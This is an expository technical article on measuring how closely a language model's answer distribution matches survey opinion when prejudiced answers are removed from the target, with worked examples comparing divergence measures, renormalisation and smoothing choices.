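# Measuring how well a language model matches public opinion when some views have been removed from the target

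## Survey targets, filtered targets and the scores that compare them

A language model has distributional alignment with a given population if it gives each answer to a question about as often as that population does. If 40 percent of American adults choose the first answer to a survey question, a model aligned with them in this way chooses it about 40 percent of the time. The term applies to questions without a correct answer, such as those about politics or taste. Researchers mainly want distributional alignment so that a model can stand in for people, for instance to test a questionnaire before paying for a real survey. They measure it by comparing the proportions of each answer in a survey with those in the model's answers and reducing the difference to a single number.

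Some survey respondents give answers that a developer does not want the model to give. A model that matched the public exactly would express prejudices as often as the public does. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) introduced OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 American survey questions that many later studies reuse. They named "matching racist views" as a case where closer alignment might be undesirable. A developer can remove such answers from the target, but the model is then meant to differ from the survey, and it is unclear which distribution it should be compared with.

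### Three kinds of pluralism

Distributional alignment is one of several ways for a model to reflect disagreement among people. *Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), a proposal for building and testing such models, distinguishes three kinds. An Overton-pluralistic model presents every reasonable answer; the name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas the public considers acceptable at a given time. A steerably pluralistic model follows a specified perspective, such as a school of ethics or a nationality. A distributionally pluralistic model is as likely to give each answer as the reference population is.

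Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, illustrate the difference with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. An Overton-pluralistic model would present the case for broad expansion, for expansion with exemptions and for no change. A steerable model, told to put people with limited mobility first, would reason from that priority. If residents split 50, 30 and 20 percent over the three positions, a distributionally pluralistic model would give those answers in the same proportions.

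Filtering a survey combines the first and last of these ideas. Sorensen and colleagues concede that a distributionally pluralistic model will often repeat a common opinion even when it is harmful, and they suggest limiting the model to a window of reasonable answers. The model would give only answers inside that window, in proportion to how common they are in the population. But their definition of "reasonable" does not set the window's limits. An answer qualifies if there is suggestive evidence for it or if "significant swaths of the population" agree with it, so a popular prejudice counts as reasonable unless someone imposes a further restriction, such as one based on safety, that survey data alone do not supply.

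### From a survey question to a target

A survey organisation puts a question with fixed answers to a sample of people. Santurkar and colleagues turn the replies into a distribution by adding up the weights of the respondents who chose each answer:

P(y) = sum of w_h over all respondents h who chose answer y, where the weights w_h add up to 1.

With equal weights, P(y) is the share of respondents who chose y. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) computed each country's target this way in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. Unequal weights correct for some groups taking part in surveys less often than others. Pew Research Center (2025), whose American Trends Panel is the source of OpinionQA's questions, adjusts its weights until the sample matches known population figures for characteristics such as age and education, then trims the extreme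 weights at the 1st and 99th percentiles. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, reproduces one resulting target, in which 53.8 percent called increasing federal spending for education a top priority, 34.0 percent called it important but not a top priority, 8.2 percent called it a lower priority and 3.9 percent said it should not be done.

Such percentages are estimates. Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026) describes a wave from August 2026 in which 5,166 of 5,602 sampled panel members responded, for a margin of sampling error of 1.6 percentage points. That is a response rate of 92 percent, but it falls to 3 percent when the calculation includes everyone who declined to join the panel or later left it. The 1.6-point margin applies to an answer that about half of respondents choose. For an answer that a tenth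 choose, the same formula gives about one point, or roughly three points within a subgroup a tenth the size of the sample.

In *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data*, Hou and Wang (2026) distinguish the population's distribution from the distribution in the observed survey, which also depends on who could be reached, who replied and how the question measured their views. A researcher who compares a model with unweighted, complete questionnaires has tested it against the people who completed them, and needs further assumptions to draw conclusions about the country. The full target, P, is the distribution of survey responses, weighted if the survey provides weights.

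### From a model to an answer distribution

Researchers can obtain the model's distribution, Q, in three ways. The oldest in this literature uses token probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary before each step. Researchers show the model a question with lettered options and record the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next token.

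Researchers then usually renormalise, which means they drop the other probabilities and rescale those of the answer letters to sum to one. The letters' total before rescaling is the option mass, and it can be small. Suppose a model puts 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05 on the four letters and the other 0.50 on words that begin a refusal. After rescaling, the letters have 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent. If the public split the same way, the model would appear to match it perfectly, even though it declines to answer half the time.

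Researchers can also ask a model the same question hundreds of times and count its answers, which avoids reading probabilities over its vocabulary. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) instead asks once for a string of 30 letters, each standing for one answer. Thirty answers give a coarse distribution. Even 30 draws from the true human proportions differed from them by 0.115 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

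The remaining procedure is to ask the model to state the percentages. Meister and colleagues found that GPT-4's distance from the human answers, averaged over three opinion datasets, was 0.229 with stated percentages, 0.278 with the 30-letter strings and 0.550 with token probabilities. An even split over the options scored 0.363, which is much better than GPT-4's result with token probabilities but much worse than its results with the other two procedures. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, compared eight procedures over 32 million simulated responses and found that stated distributions were consistently closest to the human ones. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) reports an extreme case outside opinion surveys, in which Llama 3.3 70B named only two different places when asked 300 times for one destination from Indianapolis airport,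 but 35 when asked once for a distribution.

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) argue in *Speak vs. Know* that the gap arises because stated percentages reflect what a model can report about a group, while token probabilities govern what it outputs. In their tests on the World Values Survey, the two procedures disagreed about the most likely answer on 37 percent of questions, averaged over three models. This matters for excluded answers because a model may correctly state that a tenth of the public holds a prejudiced view and still never give that view as an answer. Its stated percentages would then match the survey even though its sampled answers omitted the view.

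### The allowed set and the filtered target

Suppose a question has four ordered answers, which 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of respondents choose, and a developer excludes the fourth as prejudiced. This could happen with real items in GlobalOpinionQA, the dataset of Durmus and colleagues. One item asks respondents how strongly they agree or disagree that men make better business executives than women do.

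The allowed set, written A, contains the answers that the developer permits the model to give, here the first three. The excluded mass, written ε, is the share of the full target that falls outside A:

ε = sum of P(y) over all answers y outside A = 0.10.

The filtered target, written P_A, results from deleting the excluded answers and renormalising the rest:

P_A(y) = P(y) / (1 − ε) if y is in A, and 0 otherwise.

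Dividing 40, 30 and 20 by 0.9 gives a filtered target of 44.4, 33.3, 22.2 and 0 percent. The allowed answers keep their ratio of 4 to 3 to 2. P_A is a conditional distribution that describes the 90 percent of respondents who chose an allowed answer. It does not predict what the other 10 percent would have said if the questionnaire had offered only three options. On an ordered scale, many of them might have moved to the third answer, which is next to their own, but renormalisation spreads their share over all three.

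### Four ways to truncate a target

Deleting an answer option, as in the example, doesn't change any other question in the survey, and ε is easy to compute because the option's share is known.

A developer could instead delete the respondents who chose the excluded answer. This gives the same P_A on that question but also changes the targets for every other question those people answered. Suppose half of the full sample says yes to a second question, including everyone in the excluded tenth. Without them, the yes share falls to 40 out of 90, or 44.4 percent, although nobody objected to any answer to the second question. Researchers already drop respondents for technical reasons. For example, Ahnert and colleagues left out people with missing data on the questions they simulated.

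Filtering can also remove whole questions. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) describes a version of the World Values Survey that omits questions about income, health or personal experience, which models would probably have refused to answer. P is unchanged for each remaining question. The deleted questions don't count towards the average score, so readers cannot tell from the average alone how many respondents held the views those questions covered.

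Free text is harder to filter because there is no list of options to shorten, so someone must first sort the replies into opinions. Jo met this problem with replies such as "umbrella", "Umbrella" and "parasol", which a computer treats as three answers until a clustering step merges them. For opinions, Sorensen and colleagues suggest either grouping replies by meaning and polling people on which groups are reasonable, or listing the unreasonable opinions and using a second model to detect them. In either case, ε depends on the sorting as well as on the public. Removing a broad cluster may remove acceptable replies along with prejudiced ones. A single reply may also contain both kinds of opinion, and deleting the prejudiced sentence changes the reply without removing it from the count.

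### Missing answers are a separate matter

Surveys have gaps before any developer filters them. Some respondents say "don't know", some refuse, and some skip the question. A statistician who sets these people aside does the same arithmetic as a developer who removes a prejudiced answer. Both delete some responses and rescale the rest. But the views of people who didn't answer are unknown, and statisticians use weighting or imputation to try to make up for their absence, whereas a developer knows the removed view and has decided not to reproduce it. Wu and Bodhwani ask researchers to state whether they are estimating the human distribution or deliberately transforming it.

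The excluded mass depends on how "don't know" responses are treated. If 50 of 1,000 equally weighted respondents say "don't know" and 95 choose the prejudiced answer, the excluded mass is 9.5 percent when "don't know" counts as an answer and 10 percent when it does not. GlobalOpinionQA's sample items list "Don't know" among the options, whereas OpinionQA compares refusals separately. Because ε covers only deliberate removal, researchers have to decide how to treat missing answers when they fix P, before they remove any views. A model's refusal differs from a respondent's missing answer because the rule that excludes an answer can also cause the model to refuse.

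### Scores for comparing two distributions

A divergence measures how far apart two distributions are and equals zero when they are identical. We can try each of the common divergences on the running example by comparing P with a model that gives each of the four answers 25 percent of the time.

Total variation distance adds up the gaps between the two distributions and halves the sum:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|.

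Total variation distance is the share of answers that would have to change to turn one distribution into the other. For the even-handed model it is 0.20. Meister and colleagues define distributional alignment as the average of this distance over questions and groups, so a lower figure means a better match.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence has a direction:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)], and KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(y) log [Q(y) / P(y)].

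KL(P‖Q) is the average extra surprise of someone who expects the model's proportions but sees the public's answers, and KL(Q‖P) swaps the two roles. With base-2 logarithms, the example gives 0.154 and 0.176 bits, respectively. Gibbs and Su's *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* (2002) gives the usual convention for zeros, which makes the divergence infinite when an answer has positive probability in the first distribution and zero in the second. KL(P‖Q) is therefore infinite for any model that never gives an answer some respondents chose, and a filtered model is designed to leave out such answers.

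Minimising cross-entropy, the standard loss for language models, also minimises KL(P‖Q), because the two differ only by a quantity that does not depend on the model. Training therefore pulls Q towards whatever target the developer supplies. Jo used this loss to train a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, on OpinionQA. The average Wasserstein distance (defined below) was 0.22 across the whole dataset before training and 0.13 afterwards on questions the model had not seen.

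Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence compares both distributions with their midpoint, M = ½(P + Q):

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M).

The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence measures how much a single answer reveals, on average, about whether a respondent or the model produced it. Nielsen (2025), in *Two tales for a geometric Jensen–Shannon divergence*, notes that it never exceeds log 2, or 1 bit, even when some answers have positive probability in only one of the two distributions. Its square root, the JS distance, is a metric, so the distance between two distributions is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third. In the example, the JS divergence is 0.040 bits and the JS distance is 0.20, so readers cannot judge a result reported only as "JS". Durmus and colleagues use 1 minus the JS distance as their similarity score.

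None of these measures takes account of the order of the answers. If everyone in a survey answers "a great deal", a model that always says "a fair amount" and a model that always says "not at all" have the same total variation distance from the public. Santurkar and colleagues chose the 1-Wasserstein distance for this reason. For answers numbered 1 to N,

W₁(P, Q) = Σ |F_P(k) − F_Q(k)|, summed over k from 1 to N − 1,

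where F(k) is the combined share of the first k answers. It is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, counting the share moved times the number of steps it moves along the scale. In the example the three gaps are 0.15, 0.20 and 0.15, which add up to 0.50. Dividing by the largest possible value, N − 1 = 3, and subtracting from 1 gives an alignment score of 0.83 on OpinionQA's scale.

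Each of these formulas takes a human distribution as P, and once a developer has excluded an answer, there are two candidates. If a model never gives the fourth answer, should it be scored against the full target, in which a tenth of respondents chose that answer, or the filtered target, in which nobody did?

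## How removing answers raises or hides a divergence score

A model that never gives the excluded answer can look flawed or perfect, depending on the target and on whether the evaluator also rescales the model's probabilities. To isolate the filter's effect, suppose the model's answers follow the filtered target P_A exactly. The model then scores zero against P_A on every divergence, but it always scores above zero against the full target P, and on most measures that score depends only on the excluded mass, ε.

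### What filtering costs a model with no other errors

*Emulate or Estimate?* (2026), a study of models that simulate opinions, describes total variation distance as the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event. For P and P_A, that event is giving an excluded answer, which has probability ε under P and zero under P_A. Therefore

TV(P, P_A) = ε,

which is 0.10 in the running example, where 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of respondents choose the four answers and the developer excludes the fourth.

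The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the filtered target to the full one is almost as simple. Renormalisation multiplies every allowed answer by the same factor, 1/(1 − ε), so every term in the sum contains the same logarithm:

KL(P_A‖P) = Σ P_A(y) log [P_A(y) / P(y)] = −log(1 − ε).

At ε = 0.10 this is 0.152 bits (all logarithms in the examples are base 2).

The reverse divergence, KL(P‖P_A), is infinite however small ε is. Excluding a view held by 0.1 percent of respondents gives the same infinite score as excluding one held by 40 percent. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well models simulate human behaviour, uses total variation partly to avoid infinite scores.

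Even an unfiltered model can get an infinite score by chance if researchers estimate its distribution from samples. A model that gives the fourth answer 10 percent of the time has about a 4 percent chance of never giving it in 30 draws (0.9 to the 30th power). Over a hundred such questions, at least one infinite score is almost certain, and it makes the average infinite too. More generally, Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues (2026) proved in *A Theoretical Framework for Statistical Evaluability of Generative Models* that no finite sample is enough to compare models reliably by KL divergence, because events too rare to appear in the sample can determine its value.

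The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence stays finite. In the midpoint M, each allowed answer has probability (1 − ε/2) P_A(y), and each excluded answer has half its probability in P. The two halves of the JS divergence are therefore

KL(P‖M) = (1 − ε) log [(1 − ε) / (1 − ε/2)] + ε log 2, and KL(P_A‖M) = −log(1 − ε/2).

Their average simplifies to

JS(P, P_A) = log 2 + ½(1 − ε) log(1 − ε) − ½(2 − ε) log(2 − ε).

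Fan and Tan (2026) derived this formula for sparse attention in *On the Trade-off Between Information Loss and Generalization in Sparse Attention*. Sparse attention speeds up a language model by setting to zero the weights it gives to most earlier words and rescaling the rest. Deleting survey answers involves the same arithmetic. They proved that the divergence depends only on the removed mass and rises at an increasing rate as that mass grows. They also truncated about 270,000 rows of attention weights from GPT-2, an early language model, and the measured divergences matched the formula to within 0.00000015.

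| Excluded mass ε | Total variation | KL(P_A‖P), bits | JS divergence, bits | JS distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.014 | 0.005 | 0.07 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.074 | 0.025 | 0.16 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.152 | 0.052 | 0.23 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.322 | 0.108 | 0.33 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.737 | 0.236 | 0.49 |

The Wasserstein distance cannot be calculated from ε alone, because it also depends on where the excluded answer sits on the scale. In the running example it is 0.222, because renormalisation in effect moves the excluded tenth of respondents an average of 2.2 steps, mostly to the first two answers. If the excluded answer came second on the scale instead, with shares of 40, 10, 30 and 20 percent, the distance would be 0.122 and every other figure in the row for ε = 0.10 would stay the same.

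### Divergence or distance

Taking the square root to get the JS distance matters most when the excluded mass ε is small. The divergence is then close to ε/2 bits, so the distance is close to √(ε/2). Removing an answer that 1 percent of respondents chose gives a divergence of about 0.005 but a distance of about 0.07.

The choice of measure also affects the average over a benchmark. Suppose that one developer excludes a tenth of respondents on one question out of ten, and another excludes a hundredth on each of the ten. Both have an average total variation of 0.01 and an average JS divergence of about 0.005. But the average JS distance is 0.023 for the first developer and 0.071 for the second, so removing a few answers from every question gives a score about three times as high as removing the same total from one question.

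Researchers use both the JS distance and the JS divergence. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026), which tests models on GlobalOpinionQA, uses the distance as its main score. *Cultural Divergence Preservation* (2026), a study of simulated survey populations, uses the divergence with base-2 logarithms. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* reports the divergence with natural logarithms in some tables, with base-2 logarithms in another, and the distance in others. For the running example, the distance is 0.23 with base-2 logarithms and 0.19 with natural logarithms, while the divergence is 0.052 with base-2 logarithms and 0.036 with natural logarithms.

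The gap is easy to miss when researchers subtract the result from 1 to get a similarity. The same filtered model then scores 0.77 with the base-2 distance and 0.95 with the base-2 divergence. In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe their score as 1 minus the JS divergence and write that it was also used by Durmus and colleagues, who specify the distance. Cao and colleagues' training method raised the average score of Llama 3 8B Instruct from 0.613 to 0.823. That gain of 0.21 is only slightly larger than the 0.18 difference between the two conventions in the running example. Wu and Bodhwani ask researchers to state whether they used the distance or the divergence, and the base of the logarithm.

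### Splitting the KL divergence into three parts

Real models also make other mistakes, and a single score mixes these with the effect of the filter. KL(P‖Q) lets us separate them exactly. Let δ be the share of the model's answers that fall outside the allowed set. Let Q_A be the model's distribution renormalised over the allowed answers, and let P_X and Q_X be the public's and the model's distributions renormalised over the excluded ones.

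For an allowed answer, P(y) = (1 − ε) P_A(y) and Q(y) = (1 − δ) Q_A(y). The logarithm of their ratio is therefore a sum of two pieces:

log [P(y) / Q(y)] = log [(1 − ε) / (1 − δ)] + log [P_A(y) / Q_A(y)].

The first piece is the same for every allowed answer, and the second compares only the mix among them. Excluded answers divide in the same way, with ε and δ in place of 1 − ε and 1 − δ. Weighting each logarithm by P(y) and adding them up gives

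KL(P‖Q) = (1 − ε) log [(1 − ε) / (1 − δ)] + ε log [ε / δ]
 + (1 − ε) KL(P_A‖Q_A)
 + ε KL(P_X‖Q_X).

The first line measures whether the model gives excluded answers as often as the public does. It is zero only when δ = ε, and it is infinite when the model never gives an excluded answer that some respondents chose. The second line measures whether the model has the right mix of allowed answers, and the third does the same for excluded answers.

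Leinster (2017), in *A short characterization of relative entropy*, gives this identity as a special case of the chain rule for KL divergence. He also proves that KL divergence is the only measure, up to a constant factor, that satisfies the chain rule and three mild conditions. Total variation and JS divergence meet those three conditions, so they cannot satisfy the chain rule, and their scores do not split in this way.

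The model in the running example gives every answer 25 percent of the time, and its KL(P‖Q) is 0.154 bits. Of that, 0.105 bits come from giving the excluded answer 25 percent of the time instead of 10, and the other 0.049 come from giving the three allowed answers equally often. The third line is zero because there is only one excluded answer. If the excluded 10 percent instead consisted of 8 percent who agree with a prejudiced statement and 2 percent who agree strongly, a model that reversed those two shares and got everything else right would score 0.12 bits, all from the third line.

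### What renormalising the model removes

An evaluator who scores against the filtered target still has to decide what to do with the excluded answers that the model gives. One option is to leave Q as it is. Since the target now has no excluded mass, the split reduces to two terms:

KL(P_A‖Q) = −log(1 − δ) + KL(P_A‖Q_A).

The first term penalises excluded answers, and it grows without limit as δ approaches 1. The other option is to renormalise the model over the allowed answers too, which removes that term and leaves KL(P_A‖Q_A). The score is then the same whether the model never gives excluded answers or almost always does.

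Renormalising both sides usually lowers the score, but it can raise it. A model that answers 30, 30, 30 and 10 percent gives the excluded answer as often as the public does, so its only error is in the mix of allowed answers. Its divergence is 0.049 bits against the full target and 0.054 after renormalisation, because the full score multiplies that error by 0.9, the share of the public that gives allowed answers, and the renormalised score does not.

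Researchers who read token probabilities usually renormalise them over the listed answers, as Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner did in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023). If a developer removes a prejudiced answer from the list, renormalising discards any probability the model still puts on that view, along with the probability that it refuses to answer. If a model refuses half the time, renormalising lowers its KL divergence by exactly one bit (−log₂ 0.5).

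Removing answers can also affect training. Cao and colleagues removed options such as "refuse to answer" from the World Values Survey, then trained models to minimise KL divergence from the human answers. They computed the model's probabilities over the remaining options only, so the loss does not depend on how much probability the model gives to anything else. This mattered little in their case because respondents rarely chose the removed options. But if a developer removed a common prejudice from the list, the loss would not directly penalise the model for expressing it.

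A renormalised score also doesn't show how little probability the model gave the options before renormalisation. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed models a multiple-choice question and asked them to forecast how many of a hundred readers would answer it correctly, choosing from five numbers. The models tended to start by answering the question itself. In a test of 120 prompts on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the median total probability on the five numbers was about 10⁻¹⁵, yet the scoring procedure still returned a complete distribution over them. On average across three Qwen3 models, the resulting forecasts separated correct readers from incorrect ones no better than chance.

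A score can still be useful when option mass is low. Guo and colleagues also tested a confidence measure that compares the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next word. The median option mass was again tiny, below one in ten million, but after renormalisation the measure separated right answers from wrong ones well above chance on two question sets. Low option mass is therefore a reason to check what the score measures.

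The share of probability removed is easy to report. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) renormalises the probabilities of four questionnaire options, but first records their sum to measure how completely the model followed the answer format. *GLASS* (2025), which compares a language model with a slimmed-down version of itself, restricts both distributions to a set of tokens and renormalises them, and it notes that the set holds almost all the probability. Reporting the removed share can show whether renormalisation matters. If the removed answers hold a share ε of P and δ of Q, renormalising moves P by a total variation of ε and Q by δ, so the total variation between them changes by at most ε + δ. When both shares are near zero, the scores before and after renormalising are nearly equal.

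### Four models under three comparisons

Consider four invented models that answer the running example. Their scores follow from the definitions by direct calculation; no study measured them.

- The filtered model gives 44.4, 33.3, 22.2 and 0 percent, which is P_A itself.
- The unfiltered model gives 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, which is P itself.
- The shifted model gives 40, 30, 30 and 0 percent. It moves the excluded tenth to the neighbouring answer.
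- The inflated model gives 20, 15, 10 and 55 percent. It gives the excluded answer more than five times as often as the public does.

In the table, "target" means P in the first five rows and P_A in the rest. KL and JS divergences are in bits, and Wasserstein distances are in steps along the scale.

| Comparison | Score | Filtered | Unfiltered | Shifted | Inflated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full target | Total variation | 0.100 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.450 |
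| Full target | KL(target‖model) | ∞ | 0 | ∞ | 0.654 |
| Full target | KL(model‖target) | 0.152 | 0 | 0.175 | 0.903 |
| Full target | JS divergence | 0.052 | 0 | 0.057 | 0.179 |
| Full target | Wasserstein | 0.222 | 0 | 0.100 | 1.000 |
| Filtered target | Total variation | 0 | 0.100 | 0.078 | 0.550 |
| Filtered target | KL(target‖model) | 0 | 0.152 | 0.022 | 1.152 |
| Filtered target | KL(model‖target) | 0 | ∞ | 0.023 | ∞ |
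| Filtered target | JS divergence | 0 | 0.052 | 0.006 | 0.352 |
| Filtered target | Wasserstein | 0 | 0.222 | 0.122 | 1.222 |
| Both renormalised | Total variation | 0 | 0 | 0.078 | 0 |
| Both renormalised | KL(target‖model) | 0 | 0 | 0.022 | 0 |
| Both renormalised | KL(model‖target) | 0 | 0 | 0.023 | 0 |
| Both renormalised | JS divergence | 0 | 0 | 0.006 | 0 |
| Both renormalised | Wasserstein | 0 | 0 | 0.122 | 0 |

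Measuring total variation against the filtered target instead of the full one moves the unfiltered model from first place to third, behind the filtered and shifted models. Those two tied on the full target, but the filtered model now ranks ahead of the shifted one. The inflated model stays last.

Renormalising the model as well reverses the order of two more pairs. The unfiltered model again ranks ahead of the shifted one, and the inflated model now does too. The inflated model rises from last place to a tie for first, with a perfect score of zero, because its first three answers are in the ratio 4 to 3 to 2, as in the survey. Yet its total variation from the public is 0.45, and it gives the prejudiced answer in more than half of its replies. The shifted model, which never gives that answer, is now last.

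JS divergence also ranks the same pairs of models differently depending on the comparison. Wasserstein distance reverses those pairs and one more, the shifted and filtered models. The shifted model scores better than the filtered model against the full target, because moving respondents one step adds less distance than spreading them over the scale, but it scores worse in the other two comparisons.

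KL(target‖model) produces the strangest ranking against the full target. The inflated model scores 0.654 bits, while the filtered and shifted models score infinity. By this measure, a model that gives the excluded answer 55 percent of the time is closer to the public than any model that never gives it. The filtered and shifted models both score better than the inflated one if the target is filtered, or if the full target is kept and the direction of the divergence is reversed. In the reversed direction, the inflated model scores 0.903 bits and the filtered model 0.152. *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025) warns that swapping the human and model distributions could change the conclusion about how representative a model is. Published work uses both orders. Cao and colleagues put the human distribution first in their loss, and Dominguez-Olmedo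 and colleagues put the model's first when they compare it with census data.

Total variation and JS divergence can rank models differently when one model omits an answer, although *SimBench* found a correlation of 0.92 between the two measures and concluded that they rank models consistently. By total variation, the model that gives each answer 25 percent of the time is twice as far from the full target as the filtered model, 0.20 against 0.10. By JS divergence, it is closer than the filtered model, 0.040 bits against 0.052. JS divergence grows roughly with the square of a small error when both distributions give every answer, but in proportion to the removed share when an answer is removed.

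This comparison matters in practice because real models have come close to an even split. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues put 25 census questions to 43 models, averaged the replies over different orders of the answers, and found that the results trended towards equal shares for every option. On a question like the running example, a JS score would rank such a model, whose answers reflect nothing about public opinion, above one that reproduces every allowed view in the right proportion.

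### Smoothing and the choice of constant

Researchers who want to keep KL(P‖Q) often avoid infinite scores by smoothing, which means adding a small constant, c, to the probability of each answer and rescaling. The technique comes from estimation, where *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy* (2025) recommends it for samples that happen to contain no examples of a possible outcome. The zero is then probably an error, which smoothing corrects. But if a developer has trained a model never to give an answer, the zero is accurate, and the smoothed probabilities describe a different model that sometimes gives that answer.

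People who study text generation have the same problem, since many generators set the probability of unlikely words to zero. *On the Efficacy of Sampling Adapters* (2023) notes that many of its cross-entropy results would be infinite without smoothing. In *Sparse Text Generation* (2020), Martins, Marinho and Martins proposed a smoothed score for such generators but acknowledged that it evaluates a modified version of the distribution instead of the original.

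The score then depends on c. For the filtered model in the running example, KL(P‖Q) is 0.53 bits with c = 0.001, 0.86 with c = 0.0001 and 2.19 with c = 0.00000001. Each tenfold cut in c adds about ε log 10, or 0.33 bits, so the score does not converge as c shrinks. Because this increment is proportional to ε, a smaller c also widens the gap between groups that lose different shares of their answers.

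The inflated model scores about 0.65 bits whatever the constant, since it has no zeros to fill. So it scores worse than the filtered model at c = 0.001 and better at the two smaller values. Researchers do use constants this far apart. *Alignment Revisited* (2025), on whether models' stated preferences match their choices, adds 0.001 to the denominator, and *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization* (2025) adds 0.00000001 to both distributions. Neither paper studies filtered surveys, but someone who does could easily copy either constant as a default, and the two would rank these models in opposite orders.

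Choosing the smoothing constant that gives the best score does not solve the problem. Martins and colleagues show how to find that constant for their measure. For the filtered model it is about 0.15. The smoothed distribution then assigns about 9 percent to the fourth answer, and the KL divergence is only 0.005 bits. Smoothing has put most of the excluded view back into the distribution being scored, although the model still never expresses it.

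Leaving out the infinite term is worse, because the remaining terms for the filtered model add up to (1 − ε) log(1 − ε), which is −0.137 bits when ε = 0.1. A model that omits a tenth of the public's answers would then score better than one that matches the public exactly, which scores 0.

The way researchers collect probabilities can also introduce smoothing. Some companies' interfaces reveal only the most likely next tokens. With OpenAI's models, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues could see the top five, and gave each missing answer letter the remaining probability or the smallest observed probability, whichever was lower. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) uses a similar capped rule to fill in letters missing from the top 20 before renormalising. Suppose a filtered model puts 40, 30 and 20 percent on the allowed letters, 5 and 3 percent on two words that begin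 a refusal, and the last 2 percent on other words. The five-token rule gives that 2 percent to the excluded letter, which becomes 2.2 percent after renormalisation. KL(P‖Q) is then finite, but its value depends on how much probability the model puts on words that aren't answers.

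## The best score a filtered model can reach

A model that matches the filtered target P_A exactly still scores above zero against the full target P. Depending on the measure, another model that also avoids every excluded answer might come closer to P.

### The closest allowed distribution

A distribution is allowed if it gives no excluded answer. Several of the measures used so far are f-divergences, which have the form

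D(P, Q) = Σ P(y) f(Q(y) / P(y)),

where f is a convex function and f(1) = 0. Setting f(t) = t log t gives KL(Q‖P), and other choices give KL(P‖Q), the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence and total variation.

Suppose that Q is allowed and that at least some respondents chose each allowed answer. The ratio Q(y)/P(y) is zero for every excluded answer, so the excluded answers add ε f(0) to the sum whatever else the model does. For the allowed answers, P(y) = (1 − ε) P_A(y). Jensen's inequality, which says that the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average, then gives

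Σ P(y) f(Q(y)/P(y)) over A ≥ (1 − ε) f(Σ P_A(y) Q(y)/P(y)) = (1 − ε) f(1/(1 − ε)).

The last step holds because P_A(y)/P(y) is 1/(1 − ε) for every allowed answer and Q sums to one. If f is strictly convex, meaning that its graph has no straight segments, the two sides are equal only when Q(y)/P(y) is the same for all allowed answers. P_A is the only allowed distribution with that property, so it is the closest to P by JS divergence and by KL(Q‖P). For KL(P‖Q), f(0) is infinite, so the divergence is infinite for every allowed distribution.

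For total variation, the graph of f consists of two straight lines, so the proof does not show that P_A is the only model with the best score. Total variation adds up the amounts by which the model's probabilities fall below the public's shares. An allowed model falls short by ε on the excluded answers. If it gives each allowed answer at least as often as the public does, it falls short nowhere else and scores exactly ε. In the running example, where 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent choose the four answers and the developer excludes the fourth, a model can add the fourth answer's 10 percent to any of the first three and still score 0.10.

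The Wasserstein distance depends on how far the excluded share moves along the scale, so it is smallest when each excluded answer's share moves to the nearest allowed answer. In the running example, this produces the shifted model from the earlier comparison, with 40, 30, 30 and 0 percent. Its distance is 0.10, compared with 0.22 for P_A.

Under squared distance, the sum of (P(y) − Q(y))², the best allowed model adds the same amount to the probability of each allowed answer, as long as every allowed answer has some respondents.

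| Measure | Closest allowed distribution (percent) | Its score |
|---|---|---|
| JS divergence | 44.4, 33.3, 22.2, 0 | 0.052 bits |
| KL(model‖target) | 44.4, 33.3, 22.2, 0 | 0.152 bits |
| KL(target‖model) | none | ∞ |
| Total variation | any with at least 40, 30 and 20 | 0.10 |
| Squared distance | 43.3, 33.3, 23.3, 0 | 0.013 |
| Wasserstein | 40, 30, 30, 0 | 0.10 steps |

A Wasserstein benchmark on the full target therefore gives a developer a higher score for replacing a prejudiced view with the next milder one. If the scale runs from strong disagreement with a prejudiced statement to strong agreement, and the developer excludes strong agreement, the best allowed model replaces it with mild agreement. The model then expresses the prejudice just as often, but more mildly. On OpinionQA's scale from 0 to 1, this model scores 0.97 and P_A scores 0.93. If the developer excludes both degrees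 of agreement, the best allowed model represents everyone who agreed as mildly disagreeing.

The Wasserstein distance in effect assumes, without evidence, that respondents who could not choose the excluded answer would pick its neighbour.

Rescaling is a special case of Jeffrey's rule, a method for revising probabilities when someone assigns new totals to groups of outcomes. The rule is valid only if each outcome's share of its group's total stays the same (Diaconis and Zabell, 1982, *Updating Subjective Probability*). A developer can stipulate this assumption as a design rule, but the survey answers alone do not establish it.

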